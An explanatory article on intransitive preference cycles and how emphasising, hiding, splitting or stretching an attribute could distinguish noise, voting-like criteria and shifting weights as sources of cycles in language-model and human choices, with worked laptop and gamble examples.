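# Testing whether a language model's preference cycles come from separate criteria by changing which attribute stands out

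## Preference cycles and the question of where they come from

A preference cycle occurs when a chooser picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. No ranking of the three options agrees with all three choices. Economists and psychologists have long studied such cycles in people, and researchers now find them in the answers of language models. A cycle may arise because the chooser has one ranking but makes mistakes in applying it, or because the chooser applies several standards that disagree. A short record of choices looks much the same in either case. The difference matters because more data will recover the ranking if the cycle comes from mistakes, but there may be no single ranking to recover if it comes from conflicting standards.

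Disagreement between criteria alone can produce a preference cycle, as an example with three laptops shows. Each laptop has a score from 1 to 3 on battery life, price and speed, where 3 is best (so a 3 for price means the cheapest).

| Laptop | Battery | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose a buyer compares three laptops, two at a time, on battery, speed and price, and picks whichever is better on more of these attributes. Laptop A beats B on battery and speed, B beats C on battery and price, and C beats A on price and speed. The buyer therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which is a cycle that involves no mistakes or randomness.

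The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern in 1785 as a paradox of voting. Each column of the table can stand for a voter. The battery voter ranks the laptops A, B, C, the price voter B, C, A, and the speed voter C, A, B. Each voter is consistent, but a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. One person can produce the same cycle by ranking the options on several criteria and choosing whichever option wins on most of them. Butler and Blavatskyy (2019) make this point in *The voting paradox … with a single voter?* about individuals who weigh the attributes of risky options, and conclude that cyclical choices can be justified.

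A familiar objection to that conclusion is the money pump, which Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988) describe in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* A buyer who owns laptop B and prefers A will pay a little to swap, then pay again to move from A to C, and again to move from C back to B, ending up with the original laptop and less money. Bar-Hillel and Margalit argue that the demand for consistency does not always override other considerations, such as the appeal of the majority rule. If a person can only rank two options, not measure them, on a dozen equally important attributes, and one option is ahead on eleven, choosing it seems plainly sensible. Yet the same rule can produce a cycle once there are twelve options to compare.

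The classic experiment on this question used options with the same structure as those in the laptop table. May (1954) argued in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* that circular preferences are to be expected when people judge by numerous criteria. Bar-Hillel and Margalit recount that May asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners. The first was very intelligent, plain and well off; the second was intelligent, very good looking and poor; the third was fairly intelligent, good looking and rich. Seventeen students chose in a cycle, all in the direction predicted by picking the partner who is better on two of the three attributes. The other 45 gave consistent rankings, and 21 of those ran from most to least intelligent, which suggests that for many students one attribute outweighed the others.

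### Why one choice per pair proves little

May's 62 students made each choice once, and the count of 17 cycles is weak evidence on its own. Three pairs with two possible answers each give eight patterns, and two of these are cycles, one in each direction. Someone who flipped a coin for every pair would therefore cycle a quarter of the time, and 62 such people would produce 15.5 cycles on average.

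The direction of the cycles is better evidence. If the students had chosen by coin flip, all 17 cycles would run the same way about once in 65,000 experiments. But noise could also consist of occasional errors around a shared ranking. Suppose every student ranked A first, B second and C third, and made an error on one choice in five. The cycle May observed would then require one error, on the pair A and C, and have a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.128. The opposite cycle would require two errors and have a probability of 0.032. The observed direction would therefore be four times as likely as the opposite one, and all 17 cycles would run the same way about twice in a hundred experiments. May's result still counts against noise, but much less than the coin-flip figure suggests.

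The natural remedy is to ask the same chooser many times. People often vary in their choices when they face the same pair repeatedly, and so do language models when their answers are sampled. Repeated choices give an estimate of the choice probability, which is the long-run share of occasions on which the chooser takes one option over the other. If the task forces a choice and the probability of choosing A over B is 0.7, the probability of choosing B over A is 0.3.

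Cycles can still arise by chance when each question is repeated. The laptop scores add up to 6 in every row, so a buyer who totals them is indifferent among the three and chooses either laptop in a pair with probability one half. With an odd number of repeats, the majority in each pair is equally likely to favor either laptop, and the majorities form a cycle a quarter of the time, however many times the buyer answers. More repeats only tend to bring each majority closer to half of the answers, so an analyst has to look at the size of the majorities as well as their direction. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, warn that with small samples and probabilities near one half, statistical tests can report nonexistent violations of transitivity at extremely high rates.

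### Three conditions on choice probabilities

Transitivity requires that a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. This definition applies to fixed preferences, but researchers have restated it for choices that vary, as a condition on probabilities, in several ways that are not equivalent.

Weak stochastic transitivity requires that a chooser who takes A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also takes A over C at least half the time. If the first two probabilities are both 0.6, a probability of 0.55 for A over C passes and 0.45 fails. A failure means that the majority choices form a cycle. This has been the usual test since the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1969 experiments on gambles. The size of a majority doesn't affect the result, so a probability of 0.51 counts the same as a probability of 1.

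Strong stochastic transitivity is a stricter condition. Under the same starting condition, the probability of choosing A over C must be at least as high as the larger of the other two probabilities. If those are 0.7 and 0.8, a probability of 0.75 for A over C passes the weak condition but fails the strong one, which requires at least 0.8. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) explains the strong condition geometrically. If choice probabilities depend only on where the options lie on a single scale, the distance from A to C is at least as great as either of the two steps between them. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) describes the condition as very demanding and notes that numerous experiments refute it. Violations of strong stochastic transitivity are therefore common and do not indicate a cycle.

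The triangle inequality starts from a different thought. Any one consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". If every choice follows some consistent ranking, even a different one each time, the three probabilities can add up to no more than 2. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 add up to 2.1 and break the limit. (The same argument applied to the reverse cycle gives a floor of 1.)

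Choice probabilities can satisfy either the weak condition or the triangle inequality while failing the other. Suppose a chooser takes A over B, B over C, and C over A with probability two thirds each. These probabilities form a majority cycle and so fail the weak condition, but they total exactly 2 and satisfy the triangle inequality. If the probabilities are instead 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, they total 2.1 and fail the triangle inequality, but they satisfy the weak condition because the chooser still takes A over C seven times in ten. An analyst chooses which condition to test based on which explanation of the cycle is being examined.

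### The rival accounts

On the noise account, the chooser has one overall value for each option, and random error in reading that value produces the cycles. In *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, Makhijani and Ugander (2018) write each option's utility at a given moment as a fixed quality plus an error term, and the chooser takes the option with the higher total. In the Bradley-Terry model, the most common version, the probability of choosing A over B is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference in quality. If A is one unit better than B, and B is one unit better than C, the chooser takes A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% of the time, and A over C 88% of the time.

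Such a model cannot produce a stable majority cycle if its errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, as Makhijani and Ugander prove. The difference between two such errors is symmetric around zero, so A beats B more than half the time exactly when A's quality is higher. If A's quality is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, then A's is also higher than C's. Any cycles in the data must then come from sampling error. Errors whose distributions differ between options can produce a true cycle, even if they are independent. For example, the four Efron's dice are numbered so that, in independent rolls, each die beats the next two times in three and the last beats the first equally often.

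The multiple-evaluator account replaces the single value with several criteria. A criterion is a standard for comparing two options on one attribute, applied before the chooser forms any overall value. Each criterion ranks the options consistently, and the cycle comes from how the rankings combine. The account has two versions, which differ in what happens in a single choice.

In the voting version, every criterion counts in every choice, and the option that wins on the criteria with the greater total weight tends to be chosen. The buyer in the example at the start of this section is the simplest case, with equal weights and no error. That buyer takes A over B, B over C and C over A every time, so the three probabilities add up to 3, far above the triangle limit. The cycle arises because the buyer counts wins without regard to their size. Against B, laptop A is one point ahead on battery,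 two behind on price and one ahead on speed. Adding the points gives a tie, but counting wins favours A, because a two-point deficit then counts no more than a one-point deficit would. Bar-Hillel and Margalit treat majority rule as one member of a larger family of rules that score the difference on each attribute separately, out of proportion to its size, and then add up the scores.

Makhijani and Ugander build a statistical model of the same kind, which compares options on each attribute with random error and takes a majority vote over the results. With three attributes, it can reproduce any set of choice probabilities over three options. This flexibility is useful for prediction, but a good fit to choices among three laptops is therefore no evidence that anything like a vote produced them.

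In the turn-taking version, a single criterion, drawn at random, decides each choice. Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate this with a dissertation advisor who picks where to meet a student. The advisor teaches in a different building on each of three days and always chooses the nearer of the two places on offer. From nearest to farthest, the places rank A, B, C from the first building, B, C, A from the second, and C, A, B from the third. Over many weeks the advisor chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each. The student suspects irrationality, though each choice followed a consistent ranking. A second advisor chooses A over B and B over C 90% of the time each, and A over C 70% of the time. Moving between buildings could not produce this pattern, although it looks more orderly, because someone who chose by distance and had the first two rates would choose A over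 C at least 80% of the time.

If each attribute has an equal chance, the laptops give exactly the first advisor's figures. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers this kind of explanation for language models, suggesting that apparent incoherence may come from pooling answers that follow several coherent orderings. Whether that is right matters because people use these models to simulate survey respondents, assist with peer review and answer ethical questions, and usually summarise the answers as a single ranking or score.

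The shifting-weights account keeps one overall value but lets the weight of each attribute depend on which two options are being compared. Bar-Hillel and Margalit give the example of three scholarship candidates, each with grades in two of three subjects. X has an A in English and a B in maths, Y has a B in English and an A in history, and Z has an A in maths and a B in history. Earlier experiments had found that people give more weight to an attribute on which both options have a score. A judge who does this prefers X to Y on English, Y to Z on history and Z to X on maths.

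Something similar can happen with the laptops, even though no scores are missing. Suppose the buyer gives a weight of 0.8 to the attribute on which a pair differs most and full weight to the other two. For A against B, the attribute that differs most is price, and the sum is 1 − 1.6 + 1, or 0.4 in A's favour. The other two pairs work out the same way, so the cycle returns. Each pair has the same winner as in the voting version, so the choices alone cannot distinguish between the two accounts.

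Papers also use the term "random utility" for different accounts. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses the standard random utility model, in which the odds between two options depend only on the difference in their systematic utility. This is the noise account. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses a general random utility model, in which the variation is real fluctuation in what the decision-maker values and choices come from a mixture of consistent rankings. The turn-taking version is one such model. The standard model is a special case of the general one, so choices that satisfy the general model, and therefore the triangle inequality, do not rule out noise. A report that a language model "satisfies random utility" may exclude a majority cycle or allow one, depending on which model the term refers to.

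The question matters for AI partly because of shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes human values as influences on decisions that reinforcement builds up and particular contexts activate. *Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme, extends the idea to neural networks trained by reinforcement, suggesting that one agent may contain several such influences, which compete and bargain over what it does. The overview also concedes that the theory will probably not work out.

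The proposed test changes an attribute's salience, or how much it stands out in the prompt, without changing the facts about the options. If separate criteria produce the cycle, emphasizing battery life should shift each choice toward the laptop with the better battery score, and enough emphasis should replace the cycle with the battery ranking A, B, C. If the choices come from a single noisy value for each laptop, the same emphasis may change how attractive a laptop is, but the choice probabilities should fit a single ranking both before and after the change.

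## What each account predicts when an attribute is emphasised, hidden or split

A prompt can make battery life stand out without changing the facts about the three laptops, for instance by listing it first or mentioning it twice. The predictions below assume that this emphasis raises the weight of battery life and lowers the weights of price and speed. They are calculated from the models, not measured in an experiment, so they don't show whether wording actually changes the weights.

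Let w1, w2 and w3 be the weights of battery life, price and speed, with w1 + w2 + w3 = 1.

### Voting and turn-taking

In the voting version of the multiple-evaluator account, each attribute gives its whole weight to the laptop that scores higher on it. A beats B on battery and speed and loses on price, so it leads by w1 + w3 − w2. The larger this lead, the more reliably the chooser picks A. Log-odds are a convenient way to write that down. They are the natural logarithm of the probability of choosing A divided by the probability of choosing B, so 0 means an even chance, 1 a probability of 0.73, 2 a probability of 0.88 and 3 a probability of 0.95. Negative log-odds favour B by the same amounts. If b stands for how strongly choices respond to the lead, the log-odds in the three pairs are:

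- A over B: b(w1 + w3 − w2)
- B over C: b(w1 + w2 − w3)
- C over A: b(w2 + w3 − w1)

Since the weights add up to 1, w1 + w3 equals 1 − w2, and the log-odds of A over B are b(1 − 2w2). A therefore tends to beat B when price has less than half of the weight. Likewise, B tends to beat C when speed has less than half, and C tends to beat A when battery has less than half. The majority choices form a cycle exactly when every weight is below one half.

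The same condition applies to gambles, with events in place of attributes and their probabilities in place of weights. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2008), in *An Experimental Investigation of Violations of Transitivity in Choice under Uncertainty*, discuss three gambles on events with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Gamble A pays $10, $3 and $3 in the three events, B pays $7.50, $7.50 and $1, and C always pays $5. A pays more than B with probability 0.7, B pays more than C with probability 0.7, and C pays more than A with probability 0.6. No single event has a probability of one half or more, so a chooser who always takes the gamble more likely to pay more chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A.

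For the laptops, take b = 3 and equal weights of one third. The log-odds are then 1 in every pair, and the chooser takes A over B, B over C and C over A with probability 0.73 each. If emphasis raises the weight on battery to 0.6 and lowers the weights on price and speed to 0.2 each, the three probabilities become 0.86, 0.86 and 0.35. Only the majority choice between C and A flips, so the majority choices now follow the order A, B, C, the same as ranking the laptops by battery alone.

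Emphasising price reverses only the choice between A and B, which leaves price's own order, B, C, A. Emphasising speed reverses only the choice between B and C, which leaves speed's order, C, A, B. Each attribute is outvoted by the other two in just one pair, so giving it extra weight can reverse only that pair. Weak emphasis may reverse nothing. If battery's weight rises only to 0.45 and the other two attributes share the rest, C still beats A with probability 0.57, and the cycle survives in a weaker form. A cycle that survives a mild change of wording is therefore not evidence against voting.

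In the turn-taking version, the chooser consults one attribute per choice, with a probability equal to its weight. A beats B whenever the chooser consults battery or speed, which happens with probability 1 − w2. With equal weights, the probability is 0.67 in each pair. With battery at 0.6, the probabilities are 0.80, 0.80 and 0.40, so the same pair flips as under voting. In Regenwetter and colleagues' example of a dissertation advisor, a weight of 0.6 would mean that the advisor teaches three days out of five in the building from which the meeting places rank A, B, C.

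The turn-taking probabilities are 1 − w1, 1 − w2 and 1 − w3, so they always add up to 2, the most the triangle inequality allows. The voting probabilities add up to 2.19 with equal weights and 2.07 with battery at 0.6. Both totals exceed the limit only because b is fairly large. With equal weights and b below about 2.1, each voting probability is under two thirds, so the total is under 2. A total clearly above or below 2 is therefore evidence against turn-taking, while a total of 2 is compatible with either version.

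### A single noisy scale

Under the noise account, we can treat a laptop's overall value as the weighted sum of its three scores. With equal weights the laptops tie, so the model should choose each laptop in a pair with probability 0.50.

With a weight of 0.6 on battery, the values are 2.4 for A, 2.0 for B and 1.6 for C. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds are proportional to the difference in value. If the slope is 3, they are 1.2 for A over B, 1.2 for B over C and 2.4 for A over C, which correspond to probabilities of 0.77, 0.77 and 0.92. The majority choices therefore follow the order A, B, C. Emphasis on price gives B, C, A, and emphasis on speed gives C, A, B. All three orders are the same as under voting, so if emphasising battery replaces a cycle with battery's own ranking, the result does not distinguish the accounts.

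The strength of the preference for A over C distinguishes the single-scale account from voting and turn-taking. On a single scale, the step from A to C is the sum of the two smaller steps, so A over C is the strongest preference, at 0.92 against 0.77 for the other two pairs. Under voting it is the weakest, at 0.65 against 0.86, because battery alone favours A over C, while speed and price both favour C. In the other two pairs, a second attribute agrees with battery: speed also favours A over B, and price also favours B over C. A over C remains the weakest however strong the emphasis is, since its log-odds, b(2w1 − 1), are lower than those of A over B, b(1 − 2w2), as long as speed keeps any weight. Turn-taking gives the same pattern, with 0.60 for A over C and 0.80 for the other two pairs.

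A defender of the noise account could reply that some pairs are harder to compare than others, and that perhaps the chooser makes more errors between A and C because they are so different. He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, study a large class of models that allow for this. In these models, the probability of choosing one option over another depends on the difference in their values divided by a measure of how unlike they are. They prove that a set of choice probabilities fits some model of this kind if and only if it is moderately transitive. If a chooser takes A over B 60% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, moderate transitivity requires them to take A over C more than 60% of the time, while strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 80%.

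The laptop example shows why. The difference in value between A and C is the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C, while the distance between A and C is at most the sum of the corresponding distances. The ratio of value difference to distance for A and C therefore cannot be lower than both of the other ratios. He and Natenzon illustrate the condition with female túngara frogs choosing mates by their calls. The frogs chose call B over A in 63% of trials, A over C in 84% and B over C in 69%. The 69% figure violates strong transitivity because it is below 84%, but it is above 63%, so a single scale with unequal noise can still account for the choices.

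The voting figure of 0.65 lies below both of the other probabilities, so no model in this class can produce it. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) has a version in which distance is the sum of the differences on each attribute. With battery at 0.6, these distances are 1.2 for A and B, 1.2 for B and C, and 1.6 for A and C. The ratios of value to distance are one third, one third and one half. A over C is still the strongest preference, though by less than before.

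The only noise account that this argument doesn't rule out is one with a free error rate for every pair. Birnbaum and Schmidt use such a model, in which each person has a true preference in each pair and reports the opposite with some probability below one half. A chooser who truly ranks the laptops A, B, C, and who errs 14% of the time on each of the two neighbouring pairs and 35% of the time on A against C, would match the voting figures. In an earlier experiment, 46 of 200 people chose in a cycle, all in the same direction. Birnbaum and Schmidt show that the data fit the assumption that 23% of people really have cyclical preferences, but also the assumption that nobody does, if the error rates in the three pairs are 1%, 9% and 31%.

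Emphasising each attribute in turn makes this explanation much less plausible. The high error rate would have to affect the choice between A and C when battery is emphasised, A and B when price is, and B and C when speed is. If the chooser has one ranking throughout, error rates below one half also cannot explain a stable majority cycle that appears before any attribute is emphasised.

### The log-odds sum

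A single number captures most of this. Take the log-odds of A over B, of B over C and of C over A, and add them together. In the Bradley-Terry model each laptop has a utility u, already multiplied by the slope, and the sum is

(uA − uB) + (uB − uC) + (uC − uA) = 0.

Every utility appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum is always zero, even when emphasis changes all three utilities. For the laptops with battery at 0.6, the sum is 1.2 + 1.2 − 2.4 = 0.

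Under voting, the log-odds sum is b(1 − 2w2) + b(1 − 2w3) + b(1 − 2w1). The weights add up to 1, so the sum is b(3 − 2) = b regardless of the individual weights. With b = 3, equal weights give 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and a battery weight of 0.6 gives 1.8 + 1.8 − 0.6 = 3. Emphasis can therefore remove the majority cycle without changing the log-odds sum.

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, note that a zero log-odds sum is equivalent to a product rule, under which the cycle "A over B, B over C, C over A" is exactly as probable as the reverse cycle. In general, if a chooser answers each of the three questions once, independently, the ratio of the forward cycle's probability to the reverse cycle's is e raised to the log-odds sum. On the noisy scale with equal weights, each cycle turns up in 12.5% of such rounds, and with battery at 0.6 in about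 5%. Under voting with b = 3, the sum is 3, so the forward cycle is about twenty times (e³) as common as the reverse, turning up in 39% of rounds compared with 2%. Emphasis on battery lowers these figures to 26% and 1.3%, but the ratio remains about twenty.

Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, call this sum the curl of a triple. They use a theorem from geometry to split any set of log-odds into a part that fits a ranking and a circular part. With three options, each pair's circular part is one third of the sum. The voting log-odds with battery at 0.6 are 1.8, 1.8 and −0.6, which split into a circular part of 1, 1 and 1 and a ranking part of 0.8, 0.8 and −1.6. With equal weights there is only the circular part, so emphasising battery adds a ranking without weakening the cycle. An analyst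 who fits only a ranking to such choices will misjudge the ranking's strength, and Okahara and colleagues warn that the estimated effects of any attributes will be less accurate too.

Under voting, the sum is constant only if the total weight stays the same. If emphasis adds weight to battery without taking any from price or speed, the sum rises in proportion to the total weight, but it remains positive, and on the Bradley-Terry scale it remains zero.

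The log-odds sum is also positive under turn-taking, at 2.08 with equal weights and 2.37 with a weight of 0.6 on battery. We can therefore use it to distinguish a single scale from several criteria, but we need the sum of the plain probabilities to distinguish voting from turn-taking.

Other kinds of noise move the log-odds sum away from zero. In Thurstone's model the errors follow a normal distribution, and Hamilton and colleagues note that it usually fits data about as well as Bradley-Terry. If A beats B and B beats C under that model, each with probability 0.77, the sum is about −0.17, which is small and has the opposite sign to the sum that voting produces.

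Random answers are a bigger problem. The model in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* includes a probability of answering by coin flip, because language models sometimes refuse to choose and may state that they are picking at random. If a tenth of the answers on the noisy scale are coin flips, the sum with battery at 0.6 is 0.16. But if the emphasis is so strong that all the remaining answers follow battery's ranking, all three preferences are 0.95 and the sum reaches 2.94, almost the same as under voting. Moderate emphasis avoids this problem. The sum before emphasis also helps tell the two accounts apart, since a coin-flipping chooser with a single scale starts from zero and a voter starts from 3. The choice between A and C helps too, because coin flips can make that preference as weak as the other two but not weaker.

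### Hiding, splitting and stretching an attribute

The table gives the predictions for the prompts discussed so far and for four others. Each cell lists the probabilities of A over B, B over C and C over A. The voting figures use b = 3, and the noise figures use a slope of 3. When battery is absent from the prompt, price and speed each have a weight of one half.

| Prompt | Voting | Turn-taking | Noise |
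|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.73, 0.73, 0.73 | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 |
| Battery emphasised (0.6) | 0.86, 0.86, 0.35 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.40 | 0.77, 0.77, 0.08 |
| Price emphasised (0.6) | 0.35, 0.86, 0.86 | 0.40, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.08, 0.77, 0.77 |
| Speed emphasised (0.6) | 0.86, 0.35, 0.86 | 0.80, 0.40, 0.80 | 0.77, 0.08, 0.77 |
| Battery hidden | 0.50, 0.50, 0.95 | 0.50, 0.50, 1.00 | 0.18, 0.18, 0.95 |
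| Battery split into two lines | 0.82, 0.82, 0.50 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 |
| Battery differences doubled | 0.73, 0.73, 0.73 | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | 0.73, 0.73, 0.12 |
| Battery dominant (0.7) | 0.89, 0.89, 0.23 | 0.85, 0.85, 0.30 | 0.84, 0.84, 0.04 |

Hiding battery leaves price and speed, which favour different options in the pairs A–B and B–C. Voting therefore predicts even chances in those pairs. It predicts a very strong preference for C over A, because C is better on both criteria. On a single scale, the totals for price and speed are 3 for A, 4 for B and 5 for C, which gives a clear order of C, B, A. The accounts differ most on A–B and B–C, where a single scale predicts that B beats A and C beats B more than four times in five.

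A cycle among three criteria can continue after one of them is hidden. A voter who breaks ties at random will choose A over B half the time, B over C half the time, and C over A nearly always, so about 24% of single rounds still form the forward cycle and about 1% form the reverse cycle. On a single scale, each cycle appears in about 3% of rounds.

How strongly C should beat A depends on what happens to battery's weight when battery is hidden. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik, 2026) proposes a rule that does not redistribute this weight. The chooser notices each attribute independently, with a fixed probability. An option's chance of being chosen is the product of the probabilities of noticing each attribute on which it ranks first and missing each attribute on which it does not. The chooser may also pick nothing,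 and often does. If those cases are excluded, the rule is the same as voting when there are two options, because multiplying the odds of noticing each attribute amounts to adding log-odds. If the chance of noticing each attribute is 0.73, A beats B with probability 0.73, as in the first row of the table. With battery hidden, C beats A with probability 0.88 instead of 0.95, and the two ties remain.

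Basu Mallik and colleagues also show that choices made with only one attribute on display are enough to recover that attribute's ranking of the options. This suggests a useful extra prompt that shows only the battery scores. A voter would prefer A to C exactly as strongly as A to B, because A wins both comparisons and the margin doesn't matter. If each attribute keeps its weight of one third, the probability of choosing A is 0.73 in both cases. A chooser with a single scale would pick A over C with probability 0.88, because A is two points ahead, and A over B with probability 0.73, because A is only one point ahead.

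Splitting battery life means listing it twice, for example as hours of video and hours of web browsing, with both lines ranking the laptops the same way. If every line counts as one vote, battery life now has two votes out of four. A beats B and B beats C by three votes to one, and C and A now tie. A chooser with a single scale who cares about battery life as much as before has no reason to change its choices.

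That last assumption may fail, since two lines about battery could make battery seem more important. If battery had half of the total weight on a single scale, the probabilities would be 0.68 for A over B and B over C, and 0.82 for A over C. This would still differ from voting, where A over C falls to an even chance while the other two preferences grow stronger. No change at all would be harder to interpret, because a single scale predicts it, but so does a voter who treats both lines as one criterion. Such a voter would keep the cycle at 0.73, whereas the noisy chooser would stay at 0.50.

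Widening the differences in battery life tests whether the chooser responds to the size of an advantage or only to which laptop has it. Suppose the scores of 3, 2 and 1 stand for 12, 10 and 8 hours, and the prompt replaces these with 14, 10 and 6. A still has the longest battery life and C the shortest, so every vote stays the same, and so do the voting and turn-taking figures. On a single scale, A gains value and C loses it, so the probability of choosing C over A falls from 0.50 to 0.12, while under voting it stays at 0.73. (A rule that ignores differences below some threshold would give a different result only if the widening moved a difference past that threshold.) Unlike emphasis, this prompt changes the facts about the laptops, so it doesn't test the effect of salience.

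The procedure can also be reversed, starting with a chooser who has one dominant attribute, like the 21 students in May's experiment who ranked partners from most to least intelligent. If battery has a weight of 0.7, every account predicts the order A, B, C. The prompt then draws attention to price and speed together until all three attributes have equal weight. Voting predicts that C will overtake A as soon as battery's weight drops below one half, creating a cycle in the forward direction. If the chooser uses a single scale, the three laptops become equally attractive, and cycles in either direction are equally likely. Voting's prediction here is more demanding than predicting that a cycle will disappear. Many things can make choices more orderly, including a prompt that makes the decision easier, but few would turn a consistent ranking into a cycle in the predicted direction.

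### When the weights differ from pair to pair

In the shifting-weights account, each pair of laptops has its own weights, and the direction of the cycle depends on whether large differences get more weight or less.

In the best-known theory of this kind, Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer's *Salience and Consumer Choice* (2013), people overweight whatever is unusual among the options on offer. In their example, a shop sells a French wine for $20 and an Australian wine for $10, and a restaurant charges $40 more for each. The French wine costs $10 more in both places. In the shop that makes it twice the price of the Australian wine, so price stands out and the buyer chooses the Australian one. In the restaurant the price gap looks small, so the difference in quality stands out and the buyer chooses the French wine.

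Salience in this theory depends on the numbers, not on how a prompt presents them. An attribute of an option is salient if its level is far from the average level among the options. Salience grows as the level and the average move apart, a property called ordering. It shrinks when both rise by the same amount, a property called diminishing sensitivity, which makes the price gap less salient in the restaurant. One formula with both properties divides the distance between the level and the average by the sum of the two.

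Under this method, the average scores for A and B are 2.5 for battery, 2 for price and 1.5 for speed. Laptop A's salience is 0.09 for battery, 0.33 for price and 0.14 for speed, so its poor price stands out most. Laptop B's is 0.11, 0.20 and 0.20, so its good price and poor speed stand out equally. The main model has only two attributes, but *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) sets out a version for several. The most salient attribute keeps its full weight, the next has its weight multiplied by a number δ, which is at most 1, and the third by δ². With δ = 0.7 and equal starting weights, A's weighted average score is 1.77. B's is exactly 2 if its two equally salient attributes both keep full weight. B therefore beats A, as it would for any δ between 0 and 1, however the tie is broken.

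The other pairs contain the same three comparisons (3 against 2, 2 against 1, and 1 against 3) on different attributes, so C beats B and A beats C. The laptops form a cycle under salience theory, but in the opposite direction from the voting version.

The result does not depend on the particular formula. Herweg and Müller (2019), in *A Comparison of Regret Theory and Salience Theory for Decisions under Risk*, consider gambles, where outcomes in different events correspond to scores on different attributes. They show that if salience satisfies ordering, one large advantage always counts for more than two smaller ones that add up to it. B's two-point lead over A on price, 3 over 1, therefore outweighs A's one-point leads on battery and speed, one of which is 3 over 2 and the other 2 over 1. Regret theory, in which people try to avoid large disappointments, has the same property. For the three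 gambles described earlier, Birnbaum and Schmidt calculate that a simple version of regret theory favours B over A, C over B and A over C, the reverse of the cycle under majority rule.

A forward cycle is therefore evidence against salience theory, but it doesn't rule out shifting weights. *A Model of Relative Thinking* (Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2019) proposes that a difference matters less when it appears beside larger differences on the same attribute. When someone compares two laptops, this reduces the weight of the attribute on which the laptops differ most, and the cycle runs forward. For *Range‐Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice*, Somerville (2022) varied the prices of high- and low-quality versions of several products in a laboratory. The choices fitted relative thinking better than a rival theory in which people focus on the attributes with the largest differences.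 So there is some evidence that human shoppers shift weights in a way that produces the same cycle as voting.

How closely it resembles voting depends on g, the factor that multiplies the weight of the attribute on which a pair differs most. A g of 1.2 represents a mild version of salience theory, and a g of 0.8 a mild version of relative thinking. Around the cycle from A to B to C, each attribute contributes two one-point wins and one two-point loss. With a slope of 3, the log-odds sum is 6(1 − g), which is −1.2 when g is 1.2 and +1.2 when g is 0.8. Emphasising one attribute leaves this sum unchanged, as it does under voting. If g is 0.5, a two-point difference counts the same as a one-point difference, and every probability for these laptops is the same as under voting, with or without emphasis.

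The choice between A and C helps distinguish the accounts when the discount is mild. With g = 0.8 and a weight of 0.6 on battery, the probability of choosing A over C is 0.84, compared with 0.81 for each of the other two preferences. A over C becomes the weakest of the three only when g is below 0.75. Stretching the differences in battery distinguishes the accounts for any discount in this range. With equal weights, doubling those differences lowers the probability of choosing C over A from 0.60 to 0.23 if g is 0.8, and from 0.73 to 0.50 if g is 0.5. Under voting, that probability stays at 0.73.

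## Telling cycles from noise in experiments on people

The predictions in the last section apply to a chooser who already has a stable cycle. Psychologists have disagreed since 1969 about whether people ever have one. That year, in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky constructed options that he expected to produce cycles in some people and offered those people the same pairs many times.

### Gambles and applicants

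The main experiment used five gambles, each with one prize and otherwise nothing.

| Chance of winning | Payoff | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each gamble appeared on a card that gave the payoff in figures but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. One step down the table enlarges the black part by just 15 degrees, which is easy to miss, while the 25-cent difference in payoff is easy to see. Tversky expected some people to choose the higher payoff when two gambles were neighbours in the table, and the better chance of winning when they were far apart.

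The rule behind this prediction is called a lexicographic semiorder. The chooser compares two options on the most important attribute and decides on that alone if the difference exceeds a threshold. Otherwise the chooser moves on to the next attribute. Suppose someone puts probability first but ignores differences of up to 2/24. The $5.00 and $4.50 gambles differ by 2/24 in probability, so the chooser goes by payoff and takes $5.00. The $4.50 and $4.00 gambles also differ by 2/24, so the chooser takes $4.50. But the $5.00 and $4.00 gambles differ by 4/24, so the chooser goes by probability and takes $4.00, which completes a cycle.

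The threshold rule can produce a cycle with only two attributes. A weighted vote needs at least three, because when only two attributes conflict, either they tie or the heavier one always decides. On the laptops, the threshold rule never gives the forward cycle. If the chooser ignores one-point differences on the first attribute only, the choices form a consistent ranking. If the chooser ignores them on the first two attributes, the attribute with the two-point difference decides each pair, and the cycle runs backwards, with B chosen over A, C over B and A over C. A forward cycle among the laptops would therefore be evidence against this rule.

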